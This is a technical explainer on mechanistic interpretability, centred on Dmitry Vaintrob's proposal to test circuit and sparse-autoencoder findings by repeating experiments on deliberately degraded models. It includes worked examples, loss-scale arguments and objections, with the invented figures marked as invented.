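# Degraded models as test beds for interpretability methods

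## Background: what an interpretability experiment claims, and how precisely

A degraded model is a deliberately worsened version of a trained neural network. Researchers can repeat an experiment on it that they first ran on the original and see whether the result still holds. This practice is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The survey also reports a growing demand in the field for falsifiable and reproducible claims. In his January 2025 blog post *Dmitry's Koan*, the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob proposed degraded models as one way to test such claims.

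### A trained network and its loss

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its adjustable numbers are called weights, and the values passed between operations for a particular input are called activations. A language model is a network that takes a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training changes the weights in many small steps so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities.

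The loss is the network's average prediction error. For language models it is the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{tokens before it})$$

Loss calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats for a correct token that had probability 0.5, and 4.6 nats for one that had probability 0.01. Assigning equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. For Pythia, a family of open language models in several sizes, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports losses of 4.54 nats at 70 million weights, 3.95 at 160 million, 3.19 at 1.4 billion and 2.97 at 6.9 billion.

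No model can reach zero cross-entropy on ordinary text. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) writes cross-entropy as the sum of the text's entropy, meaning its own unpredictability, and the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. A better model reduces only the divergence. Since nobody knows the exact entropy of ordinary text, researchers can measure how far a model's cross-entropy is below that of random guessing, but not exactly how much further it could fall.

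### The main experiments

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Predicting the right name is called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, does this. They measured the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names before it converts scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 such sentences, the gap averaged 3.56 in favour of the right name, or odds of about 35 to 1.

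Ablation means switching a component off and watching what breaks. The crude way is to set its output to zero, but later components may rely on its usual average value, so Wang and colleagues replaced the output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. When they ablated GPT-2's "name mover heads", the components that copy "Mary" to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the job. (A head, short for attention head, is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.)

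In activation patching, researchers run the network on one input and replace some of its activations with ones recorded on another. If they replace one head's activations with those from a sentence with three random names, and the network's preference for "Mary" shrinks, that head was carrying information about the names.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that carries out a given behaviour. Researchers find one by patching components in turn, tracing effects backwards from the output. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification has 26 heads and amounts to three steps: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. GPT-2 small kept 87% of its logit difference when everything outside the circuit was ablated. The task is still used as a benchmark, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

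A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained to represent the activations of the network under study as a few active features from a very large set. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. Their paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, warns that an explanation of a feature can score well even when it is far too broad. For example, a feature might be active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" and almost nowhere else. The explanation "the word *stop*" covers every occasion on which that feature is active, but it also covers many other uses of the word.

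A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict some property of the input, such as whether a review is positive. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the probe alone cannot show whether the network uses it.

All of these methods give imperfect scores, and it is rarely clear what the shortfall means. "Interpretability in the Wild" tested the indirect-object circuit adversarially, searching for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full network differently. Some sets opened a gap of 3.09 in logit difference, nearly as large as the whole effect. The paper also tested a cruder circuit without the backup heads. On the simple test, this circuit came closer to the full network than the careful circuit did (a gap of 0.1 against 0.46), although it lacked parts that the network demonstrably falls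 back on. A close match to the network's output is therefore weak evidence that an explanation includes the right parts.

### Loss recovered, and the choice of baseline

For SAEs the usual score is "loss recovered". *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the procedure step by step. The experimenter runs the language model three times on the same held-out text: once untouched, once with the activations at one layer set to zero, and once with those activations replaced by the SAE's reconstruction of them. Then

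$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

where the baseline is the run with zeros. An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and a perfect one 100%.

The share of loss recovered depends on the baseline, as an invented example shows. Suppose the loss is 3.0 nats for the clean model, 3.45 with the SAE's reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros in place of the layer's activations. The SAE has recovered 8.55 of 9.0 nats, or 95%. If the baseline is instead the layer's average activation, and this gives a loss of 4.5, the same SAE has recovered only 1.05 of 1.5 nats, or 70%. Zeros made the model worse than a uniform guess over its vocabulary, so most of the 95% reflects only that the reconstruction avoids damage this severe.

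Real cases are similar. The GPT-4 autoencoder of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2% against the zero baseline, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place had the loss of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. They recommend reporting that comparison instead. The figures in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* allow a similar comparison. A standard SAE raised the loss of the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model by 0.238 nats to 3.20, slightly worse than the 3.19 of the intact 1.4-billion-weight model, which is about a fifth of the size. If zeroing the layer had produced a loss of 10 nats (an assumed figure), the same SAE would have scored close to 97%.

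Loss recovered is still widely used. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, treats the balance between sparsity and faithful reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for judging one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because in one comparison an SAE whose output directions could move only a little from their random starting values matched fully trained SAEs on loss and sometimes beat them.

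### Precision and its two extremes

Vaintrob generalizes this problem with scores into a principle: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." He admits that this sounds banal. He supports it with two extremes that almost everyone would reject, then argues that milder versions of both appear throughout interpretability research.

The n-gram model is at the coarse extreme. It counts how often each token follows the preceding n − 1 tokens and predicts from those counts. It needs no neural network and fits on a personal computer. Vaintrob claims that n-grams of three or four tokens account for almost all of the loss reduction between an untrained transformer (the standard architecture of language models) and a large model from Meta's Llama family.

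How close the share comes to "almost all" depends on the vocabulary and on the stronger model used for comparison. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, for models trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia. A 5-gram model scores 150.2 and a transformer 47.1, or 5.01 and 3.85 nats. If an untrained network guesses evenly over a vocabulary of between 8,192 and 65,536 tokens, the range that the paper lists, then the 5-gram model accounts for 78% to 84% of the transformer's improvement. The share is higher on an older benchmark. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) reports a perplexity of 67.6 for a 5-gram model, which a combination of the best techniques of the time cut by 35%. The vocabulary had 793,471 words, according to *Skip-gram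 Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014), so an even guess has a loss of 13.6 nats and the 5-gram model's share is 96%. Part of that high share is again due to the bad baseline, because a larger vocabulary raises the loss of an even guess and makes any trained model look better by comparison.

So the n-gram model explains most of the loss, but it does not explain the network. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a 5-gram model predicts the next word from only "gave a drink to". "Mary" lies outside its window, so it can only predict whatever usually follows those four words. There is a similar gap in grammar. On the Poverty of the Stimulus paper's tests, in which a model must prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair, the Wikipedia-trained 5-gram model averaged 51.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and the transformer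 averaged 66.8%.

Such differences change the loss only slightly because it is logarithmic. The 35% cut in perplexity that Chelba and colleagues report is only a 10% cut in cross-entropy, and much of what makes one language model better than another corresponds to the last few tenths of a nat of loss.

A more flexible use of n-grams approximates transformers better. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) allowed rules that skip or ignore some earlier tokens, and for each context picked the rule that came closest to the transformer's own prediction. The chosen rule agreed with the transformer on the most likely next token in 79% of cases for simple children's stories and 68% for Wikipedia. Nguyen says this describes the transformer but doesn't explain it, because the method can't predict in advance which rule will fit. According to research reviewed in *Language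 Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), the resemblance to n-grams is strongest early in training.

The strictest standard would require an interpretation to reproduce everything the network does, including the effects of noise that training left in the weights. The list of weights already meets this standard because it predicts every output exactly, but a human reader learns nothing from it. Even a correct description of the algorithm behind a behaviour would fail, since the network carries out that algorithm only approximately.

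### Why some imprecision is unavoidable

Vaintrob names four sources of error that any nontrivial network contains. One is noise in the data. Photographs have artefacts, labels are sometimes wrong, and a writer's choice of words depends on moods and distractions that no model has access to. Another is that the data are finite. Even all the cat photographs in existence are only a sample, probably too small to determine every detail of how cats can look.

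Training also adds randomness, through the starting weights, the order of the examples and the size of the steps. Nguyen trained the same transformer five times on the same stories, shuffled differently each time, and the five copies gave clearly different predictions for some contexts. N-gram rules tended to fit well where the copies agreed. An explanation that accounted for every prediction of one copy would therefore partly be explaining the effects of the order in which that copy saw the stories.

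The fourth source, which Vaintrob thinks people forget most often, is that a network usually cannot exactly compute the clean mathematical function in a researcher's explanation. A network whose basic operation is piecewise linear, for example, can only approximate a smooth curve with straight segments, and no amount of data or training removes the error completely. He complains that theoretical papers sometimes treat one source carefully, usually the finite sample, and assume without argument that it outweighs the rest.

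An interpretation therefore has to leave something out. Vaintrob wants it to keep behaviours that help on many different inputs and drop what the network has merely memorised. He accepts loss on unseen text as a rough proxy for that distinction. An explanation's loss scale is the level of loss at which it is supposed to hold.

### Degraded models

An experiment at a chosen loss scale requires a network with that loss. Vaintrob imagines a series of models M_c that runs from a model with random output at c = 0 to the target model at c = 1. The target model is the fully trained network that the experiment is meant to explain. Any M_c between these two is a degraded model, with a loss above the target's and below that of random guessing. Where possible, models with nearby values of c should have similar weights and circuits. The hope is that, as c decreases, a real mechanism will outlast the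 finer detail around it, while an artefact of the experiment will not.

There are several ways to build such a dial. Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), for example, tracks the loss of Pythia checkpoints on n-gram-generated text. Tempered sampling, which Vaintrob favours, draws new weights at random from near the trained ones, with a preference for low loss and a temperature that sets how much extra loss to tolerate. Weight removal deletes or coarsens the weights that seem to matter least. Separately trained small networks, such as the 70-million-weight Pythia compared with the 6.9-billion-weight version, have a higher loss because they had less capacity from the start. Randomised networks have random values in place of some or all of their trained weights. They serve as a negative control,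 because a finding that also appears in them does not depend on what the replaced weights had learned.

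## The case for repeating an experiment on a degraded model

Vaintrob recommends degraded models because the results of ordinary interpretability experiments are ambiguous. An experimenter who changes a network to isolate one behaviour also makes it worse at other things, and that damage may cause the result. *Dmitry’s Koan* mixes this point with several others, and one reader asked why anyone would use the degraded model. The next day Vaintrob made this argument alone in a shorter post, *Why you should try degrading NN behavior in experiments*.

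### The argument

The case begins with the claim that changing a network to find or produce a behaviour always lowers its performance. "Always" is too strong, since some interventions lower performance very little, including one in the paper that Vaintrob uses as his example. But the damage can be large. Bushnaq estimates in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting a single SAE usually leaves a language model performing like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying circuits of SAE features requires SAEs at several layers at once, which can lower performance further. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside the range the network produces on its own.

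Given the damage, the intervention may have isolated a real circuit imprecisely, or it may have combined pieces of several other circuits into something that behaves as the experimenter expected, although the network never uses those pieces together in that way. Vaintrob thinks the two possibilities are hard to tell apart because an experimenter can adjust so many parameters, and because most parts of a network take part in several unrelated computations.

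False positives of this kind do occur. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can succeed through an otherwise dormant parallel pathway, while Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is in practice. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives a reason to expect few such cases: abnormal activations should harm performance much more often than they help it. This reasoning helps when success means that the network keeps working, but not when experimenters remove some components and take the resulting failure as proof that those components mattered, because general damage can cause the same failure.

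Vaintrob's remedy is to simplify the network before experimenting on it. If degradation removes the surrounding circuits but spares the one under study, fewer pieces remain from which an artefact could form. He compares this to heating hydrogen gas until its molecules break up into single atoms. The remedy depends on the real circuit withstanding degradation better than the circuits around it. Vaintrob expects general mechanisms to do so, at least under his preferred method of randomly sampling nearby weights.

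Ideally, at some level of degradation, the intervention no longer makes the network noticeably worse, and the effect that the experimenter originally saw still occurs. What counts as "worse" depends on the intervention. If it removes the supposed circuit, performance on that circuit's own task has to fall, so "worse" can only refer to performance on other inputs. If it keeps the circuit and disrupts everything else, the right measure is performance on the task itself.

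A network that meets both conditions gives evidence for a real circuit, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often artefacts would meet them too. Nobody seems to have measured how often real circuits or artefacts meet both conditions, so the figures in this paragraph are invented. Suppose that real circuits do so 80% of the time. If artefacts do so 10% of the time, a researcher who started at even odds should end up 89% confident that the circuit is real. If artefacts do so 60% of the time, the researcher should end up only 57% confident.

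### The procedure

In the series M_c, let L_0 be the loss of the random model M_0 and L_1 that of the target model M_1. Vaintrob also imagines a model M_∞ with perfect or near-perfect loss, but no one has to build it. The experimenter first puts the finding into a form that can be rerun, either as a prediction about a fixed set of inputs or as a measurement f(M) that yields a number for any model M. Then the experimenter picks a loss L with L_0 > L > L_1 and does the following:

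1. Measure the loss L_c of the degraded models as a function of c.
2. Find the value c* at which L_c* is approximately L.
3. Run the experiment on M_c*.

In an invented example, a language model has a loss of 3.00 nats on ordinary text and closes brackets correctly 92% of the time, where guessing among four types of bracket would give 25%. Researchers suspect that six attention heads are responsible for closing brackets. When they ablate those heads, bracket accuracy falls to 35%. But the loss on text without brackets also rises by 0.40 nats, so the heads do other things too, and bracket accuracy may have fallen only because the ablation damaged the model as a whole.

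The researchers choose a loss scale of 3.50 nats, find that c = 0.6 gives this loss, and ablate the same heads in M_0.6. The table shows what they might see at this and other values of c. The last two columns show alternative results, one if the bracket circuit is real and the other if it is an artefact of general damage.

| c | Loss of M_c (nats) | Extra loss on text without brackets after ablation | Bracket accuracy, heads intact | After ablation, if the circuit is real | After ablation, if it is an artefact |
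|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.00 | 0.40 | 92% | 35% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 3.20 | 0.20 | 90% | 34% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 3.50 | 0.03 | 86% | 31% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 6.50 | 0.01 | 27% | 26% | 26% |

On the target model, the bracket-circuit and general-damage explanations predict the same result. At c = 0.6 their predictions differ, because the ablation now does almost no harm on other tasks. If bracket accuracy still collapses, general damage is a poor explanation. If it stays at 82%, the six heads were probably never a bracket circuit. By c = 0.2 the comparison again can't distinguish the two explanations. The ablation does almost no harm on other tasks only because the model already performs so poorly on them, and the model can barely match brackets even with every head in place.

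The experiment has to stay the same at every level of degradation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) corrupted inputs to GPT-2 small with random noise and found that the amount of noise changed which components appeared important. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that changing the patching method or the measure of success can yield a different circuit for the same model and task. If experimenters adjust these choices for each degraded model, they cannot attribute a change in the result to the degradation.

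Vaintrob sees nothing wrong with studying a narrow behaviour, such as indirect object identification, on the fully trained model alone. The loss scale matters when researchers claim to have characterised a behaviour completely, because they then have to say how much of the network's performance their description is supposed to cover.

### Vaintrob's example: asking one story another story's question

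The paper Vaintrob would like to see rerun, *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023), makes a claim of this broad kind. It studies how language models answer a question about information in the prompt. For example, one prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city. Another tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name, so the model should answer "Bob".

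The experimenters ran the model on the Bob prompt but, at one layer, replaced the last token's residual stream (the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to) with the one from the Valencia prompt. They left the earlier tokens unchanged. They repeated this for each layer and averaged the results over 100 pairs of prompts.

In Pythia-2.8b, which has 2.8 billion weights, the outcome depended on the layer:

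- Patches before layer 13 changed nothing, and the model still answered "Bob".
- Patches around layers 15 and 16 made it answer "Paris". This is the answer to the Valencia prompt's question, but taken from the Bob prompt's story, and the model gave such answers as reliably as it answers ordinary questions.
- Patches after layer 27 made it answer "Valencia", as if it had read only the other prompt.

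Variengien and Winsor conclude that by the middle layers the last position holds a representation of what the question asks for, and that later layers use it to look up the answer in the text. They ran the experiment on 15 tasks and 18 models, which ranged in size from 125 million to 70 billion weights. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the mixed answer kept at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to a correct answer.

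Vaintrob's summary of the result is that the early layers gather all the information from the context and the late layers only post-process it. This doesn't match the paper, where the late layers do the retrieving, but his proposed rerun could test either description. The experimenter would apply the patch to a range of degraded models and compare each one's loss after patching with its own loss L_c on the same prompts. If the two losses were equal or nearly equal at some c, Vaintrob would count this as "definitive evidence" for the description at that loss scale.

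Both losses should come from the same degraded model. Comparing the patched *target* with the unpatched degraded models would show nothing, because their losses range from the target's level up to that of random guessing, so almost any amount of damage to the target would match one of them. Even a comparison within the same degraded model isn't definitive, because if a model can no longer answer questions, its performance also won't drop when it is patched. Variengien and Winsor counted only combinations in which the model answered more than 70% of the prompts correctly. A rerun would need a similar threshold for every degraded model.

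Pythia-2.8b may also be the wrong place to start. The middle-layer patch already works almost perfectly there, so degrading the model could improve the result only slightly. The eight combinations that fell below 70% would be more informative. Some of them pair large models with an abstract pattern-copying task, where the effect seems to be absent. If the mixed answer appeared in degraded versions of those models, it would suggest that other circuits had been masking the division between question and lookup.

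Variengien and Winsor checked for an artefact in a different way. They wrote a reference prompt that paired the first prompt's question with the second prompt's story, ran it without any patch, and compared the components that produced the answer. The components' effects on the output and their attention patterns differed by less than 12% between the patched run and the natural one. This is good evidence that the patch triggers the model's normal lookup, at least for the one model and task they examined this closely. Where such a natural reference prompt exists, using it is more direct and takes less work than testing a series of degraded models. Many interventions, such as deleting a component, have no natural counterpart.

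The same case study shows why researchers rerunning an experiment have to specify the level of detail they are testing. No fixed set of components retrieved the city. Some heads helped only if the city had a particular name; one responded to "Cusco". A degraded model might lose several of these specialised heads and still process the question in its middle layers and retrieve the answer in later ones. The degradation would then make a circuit diagram naming individual heads inaccurate, but not the layer-level description.

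### What a good degradation has to do

Almost any change to a trained network raises its loss, so degrading one is easy. One commenter on *Dmitry's Koan* pointed out that an experimenter could move all the weights in a straight line until the loss reached the desired level. This method takes little compute and sets the loss precisely. But the argument also requires the degradation to destroy memorised details before general mechanisms, and there is no particular reason why this method should do that.

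Above all, the degraded model should contain a subset of the target's circuits and few behaviours of its own. Otherwise a finding could describe something that the degradation created. Suppose a damaged network loses its bracket circuit and falls back on always using the most common closing bracket. An experimenter might then find a real mechanism for this fallback, but one that the target model never uses. Vaintrob says only that a good degradation is "likely" to meet this requirement, so researchers would have to check each method.

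Loss is an imperfect measure of how degraded a model is, because a network can often lower its loss just by scaling up its output scores, which makes it more confident without changing any of its answers. GPT-2 small's average preference for the right name in the indirect-object task, a logit difference of 3.56, corresponds to a loss of 0.028 nats if the choice is only between the two names. Halving every score would raise the loss to 0.156 nats, more than five times as much, so the model would count as degraded even though all its circuits were intact and it still chose the same name every time. Vaintrob suggests measuring accuracy instead where this could be a problem. He also warns that fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) changes the loss unpredictably, so the method is easier to apply to models that have had only their initial training.

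Average loss can also barely change when a circuit is removed. In *Logits, log-odds, and loss for parallel circuits*, Vaintrob describes an idealised network in which independent circuits answer the same yes-or-no question and their scores are added, which multiplies the odds. If each circuit alone is right with odds of 100 to 1, two together are wrong about once in 10,000 cases and three about once in a million. Removing the third circuit makes errors a hundred times more frequent but raises the loss by only about 0.0001 nats, too little to notice in the average loss on ordinary text. An experimenter should therefore also track the degraded model's performance on the task under study.

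The procedure needs several models, so the compute required to obtain them matters. Vaintrob estimates that sampling nearby weights takes somewhere between the compute needed to fine-tune a model and that needed to retrain it. Published training checkpoints require no extra compute, but developers have not released them for many important open models.

Lastly, the degradation must not be built around the hypothesis. Vaintrob calls a degradation that meets this condition "natural". If the researchers in the bracket example had produced M_0.6 by deleting whatever else depended on their six heads, the ablation would have been harmless on other text by construction. The choice of c can introduce the same bias. Vaintrob advises degrading as far as possible while the effect is still visible, but someone who tries twenty settings and reports only the best is more likely to report a result that arose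 by chance. Reporting the result at every setting, as in the table above, avoids this.

### Objections

The most basic objection came from the reader who saw no need for a degraded model, since researchers want to understand the original model, M_1, and an experiment on the degraded model, M_c, is about M_c. Vaintrob replied that using the degraded model removes confounders, and that an effect is real if it survives a degradation not designed with it in mind.

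This answers the objection only if the degraded model's circuits are a subset of the target's, and similar performance doesn't guarantee that. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) followed a small recurrent network trained to report whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The researchers looked for the smallest set of units that could carry the answer from one input to another in more than 90% of cases. That set shrank from four units to three between two checkpoints, both with 100% accuracy. The example is mild, since the success rate of the best three units only had to cross the 90% threshold, but it shows that a circuit's exact membership can change between neighbouring models without any change in accuracy.

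A degraded model that keeps only a subset of the target's mechanisms can also mislead. If a degradation destroyed GPT-2 small's backup heads first, removing the main name-copying heads would have a large, clean effect. The resulting description of the circuit would be accurate for the degraded model but would omit the target's backup heads. It seems best to use the degraded model to decide whether a circuit is real, then return to the target to find what else is involved.

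Another commenter raised the possibility that some abilities appear abruptly, whereas the dial makes most sense if circuits improve gradually as c increases. An algorithm that is simple in principle may still need so much machinery that it only becomes useful above a certain network size. The commenter's example was in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. An explanation based on such an algorithm would fit well only near one setting of the dial.

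Abrupt abilities make a negative result hard to interpret. Under the invented odds used earlier, real circuits pass the test 80% of the time and artefacts 10%, so a failure lowers the researcher's confidence from 50% to 18%. If slight degradation often removes the behaviour, so that even real circuits pass only 30% of the time, a failure lowers confidence only to 44%. The test is therefore better at supporting a finding than at refuting one.

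In the same exchange, Vaintrob largely agreed that circuits pose a problem by fading instead of switching off. He expects a circuit to weaken exponentially once the sampling temperature exceeds a level specific to that circuit. He notes that in physics, different forces matter at temperatures many orders of magnitude apart, so heating can eliminate one and leave another untouched. He doubts that neural networks have such wide gaps, except perhaps for some simple circuits, and guesses that most phenomena "decay more messily". This makes the ideal outcome he described less likely. At most settings the competing circuits will be partly present and the real one partly damaged, so researchers will have to compare how fast each effect declines.

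An experiment on a single degraded model can mislead by chance. Suppose a network has one robust circuit and two fragile ones, A and B. Random degradation to a given loss may usually destroy either A or B, but not both. If the supposed circuit were really an artefact of A, a sample in which only B had broken would wrongly confirm it. Vaintrob suggested using a single sampled set of weights, which could miss this error. Several samples at the same loss would reveal it, because the effect would appear in some and not in others.

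### How far to degrade

The procedure leaves the loss L open. In *Dmitry's Koan* Vaintrob proposed a default that he called the natural scale, which is the gap between a model's loss and the best loss possible:

$$\text{natural scale} = L_1 - L_\infty$$

He would use the loss of a much better model in place of the unknown L_∞. For Anthropic's Claude 2, he suggested the gap L(Claude 2) − L(Claude 5), although Claude 5 did not yet exist. He reasons that an imperfect network approximates a better one, so the gap between their losses roughly measures the imperfect network's own noise. A behaviour would count as general if it persisted after the loss was increased by about this much. A commenter used made-up losses of 3.5 nats for Claude 2 and 0.5 for Claude 5, in which case the experimenter would degrade Claude 2 until its loss reached 6.5 nats.

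The Pythia losses quoted in the background section show how much this depends on the model. If the 6.9-billion-weight version, at 2.97 nats, represents the best possible model, then the 1.4-billion-weight version has a gap of 0.22 nats, and the experimenter would degrade it by the same amount, from 3.19 to 3.41. The 160-million-weight version has a gap of 0.98 nats, and degrading it by that much gives a loss of 4.93, which is worse than that of the intact 70-million-weight version. Both gaps are underestimates, since 2.97 nats is surely not the best possible loss.

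In the discussion, Vaintrob said that the natural scales of models like Claude 1 are much too fine for most current experiments, and that he had something much rougher in mind. The SAE results explain why. One standard SAE raised the loss of the largest of these Pythia models by 0.238 nats, slightly more than the gap for the 1.4-billion-weight version. A degradation of that size would probably not remove everything that such a crude intervention disturbs.

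Vaintrob contrasted the natural scale with an even finer one from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how networks generalise. This "Watanabe scale" is roughly how much a network lowers its loss by memorising one training example, on the order of (ln n)/n for n examples. With a million examples, it is about 0.00001 nats. He considers it the wrong choice for most interpretability work because it depends only on the amount of training data, not on the network or the behaviour under study.

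There is currently no formula for L. Vaintrob admits that the natural scale may not separate general from memorised behaviour well, and that loss may not be the best measure of precision. He later advises degrading the model until the effect is about to disappear, which sets the level separately for each experiment.

### Attempts to test the proposal

No published study seems to test whether a disputed interpretability finding is real by repeating the experiment on degraded models, though several pieces of work come close.

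Vaintrob's follow-up post *Efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons* mentions experiments with Nina Panickssery on small networks that learn addition modulo a prime number. As noise increased, the networks lost memorised sums before the general method of addition. Researchers already know this general method well, and the result supports the assumption that a degradation can remove detail first. The experiments did not involve a doubtful finding, so they don't show whether degradation also removes artefacts.

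*Structural Inference* (2025) uses the same kind of sampling on a small language model. For each attention head, at 29 points in training, it estimates how the loss, averaged over many sampled sets of weights, changes when researchers mix in a little text of a particular type. One commenter thought Vaintrob was proposing averages over samples like these, but Vaintrob replied that his suggestion was simpler, an ordinary experiment run on a degraded network.

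The closest study is *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). Ji and colleagues first used interventions to identify a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B. Then, at all 154 published checkpoints, they slightly changed the weights of each of the model's 144 components, one at a time, and measured how sharply its predictions responded. The more a component matters to the task, the more changing its weights should disturb the predictions. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in this sensitivity correlated with changes in the component's causal effect (median rank correlation 0.51), but much of this was a trend shared by the whole model. The earlier checkpoints were worse at matching brackets, so the study did repeat its measurements on degraded models. The weight changes did not degrade the model further,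 because Ji and colleagues deliberately kept them small enough to preserve its predictions. They used the checkpoints to compare sensitivity with causal effect as the circuit formed, not to decide whether a doubtful finding was real.

A direct test would need findings that researchers already know to be false. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* shows how such findings can be made. It adds pathways to a real model that have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so the model's normal computation stays the same and the experimenters know which interventions give the right answer through the wrong mechanism. Researchers could degrade such a model step by step and record whether the false results disappear before the true ones. This would measure the rate at which artefacts survive, which is missing from Vaintrob's argument.

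## What makes a behaviour general

In *Dmitry’s Koan*, Vaintrob asks for a degradation that preserves "all the most general behaviors of suitably bounded complexity". This requires defining "general", which can be done in several ways.

Vaintrob places behaviours on a spectrum from memorization to generalization. At the narrow end, a network has stored the answer to a single training example. It usually has room to do so. He points to evidence that networks need only a fraction of their parameters for whatever generalises, and that each spare direction in the space of weights can store about one example. If a network that reads handwritten digits needs a tenth of its parameters to tell digits apart, it can use the rest to store the answers for confusing images. At the broad end are behaviours that help almost everywhere. Much of what a language model learns lies in between, as these five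 cases illustrate:

- word-pair statistics, such as predicting "the" after "of" because it often comes next
- a quotation from a niche work of genre fiction, which fans have posted online a few dozen times (Vaintrob's example)
- the fact that Paris is the capital of France
- two-digit addition, such as 47 + 38
- copying a repeated pattern: if "Zorvik Plen" occurred earlier in a text, predicting "Plen" when "Zorvik" comes up again

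### Why test loss is not enough

A behaviour is usually defined as general if it lowers the loss on data the network did not train on. This definition excludes stored answers to examples that never recur, but it includes the quotation.

Suppose the quotation appears in 40 documents, and researchers set aside a random tenth of all documents for testing. On average, 36 copies will be in the training data and 4 in the test data. The chance of no copy being in the test data is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. A network that memorised the passage in training will predict the test copies well. A smaller test set doesn't solve the problem. If it holds one document in a thousand, most such quotations will be missing from it, but repeated passages will still be about as common per document as in the training data. Over thousands of quotations, memorising them therefore lowers the test loss by about as much as the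 training loss. Only memorising text that occurs once creates a gap between the two losses.

shash42 points out in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that keeping exact copies of training data out of a benchmark is no longer sufficient, because language models now answer correctly even when a question is misspelled or newly phrased. To remove near-copies as well, researchers have to decide how similar is too similar. "Paris is the capital of France" also appears in many documents. If researchers delete every restatement of it, knowing the fact no longer improves the test loss, but if they keep the restatements and apply the same rule to the quotation, knowing the quotation improves the loss too. They would therefore have to decide what counts as memorised before they could use test loss to identify it.

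### Four other definitions

Vaintrob suggests measuring a behaviour's breadth by how likely the network is to make *essential* use of it on a random new text. A circuit can be active without affecting the prediction, so researchers would have to remove it and count how many predictions get worse. By this measure, the quotation is very narrow, and so is two-digit addition, because ordinary prose rarely requires it. Breadth depends on the choice of text as well as on the network, so the same addition circuit would count as broad in a collection of school workbooks.

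In the discussion of his post, Vaintrob favours a ratio:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{loss saved}}{\text{complexity}}$$

Complexity here is a kind of description length. *The memorization generalization spectrum and learning*, another post in Vaintrob's series, defines it as the negative logarithm of the probability that a random program performs the task. A short program that performs the task still works when followed by a comment sign and any characters, so a task with a short solution also has many long ones. For neural networks, a behaviour is simple if a large share of the possible weight settings produce it.

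To lower the loss on a passage by 75 nats in total, a network has to store about 75 nats of information about it. If the passage occurs 40 times in the training data, the network saves 3,000 nats, or 40 for each nat stored. The efficiency of verbatim memory is therefore roughly the number of copies, ignoring the information needed to recognise where the passage begins. Picking Paris out of about 1,100 cities takes 7 nats. If this saves 5 nats on each of 100,000 occasions, the network saves about 71,000 nats for each nat stored. These figures are invented, but they show how memorising a fact can be far more efficient than memorising a quotation.

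Efficiency can also vary within what looks like a single behaviour. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion word pairs. Storing that "the" often follows "of" is very efficient, while storing a pair that occurs 40 times is no better than storing the quotation. To add two-digit numbers, a network can store an answer for each of the 8,100 ordered pairs, or it can store the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, draw a similar contrast but measure efficiency differently. They call a circuit efficient if it produces larger output scores from weights of the same overall size. They hypothesise that memorising circuits become less efficient as the training set grows, while generalising circuits do not.

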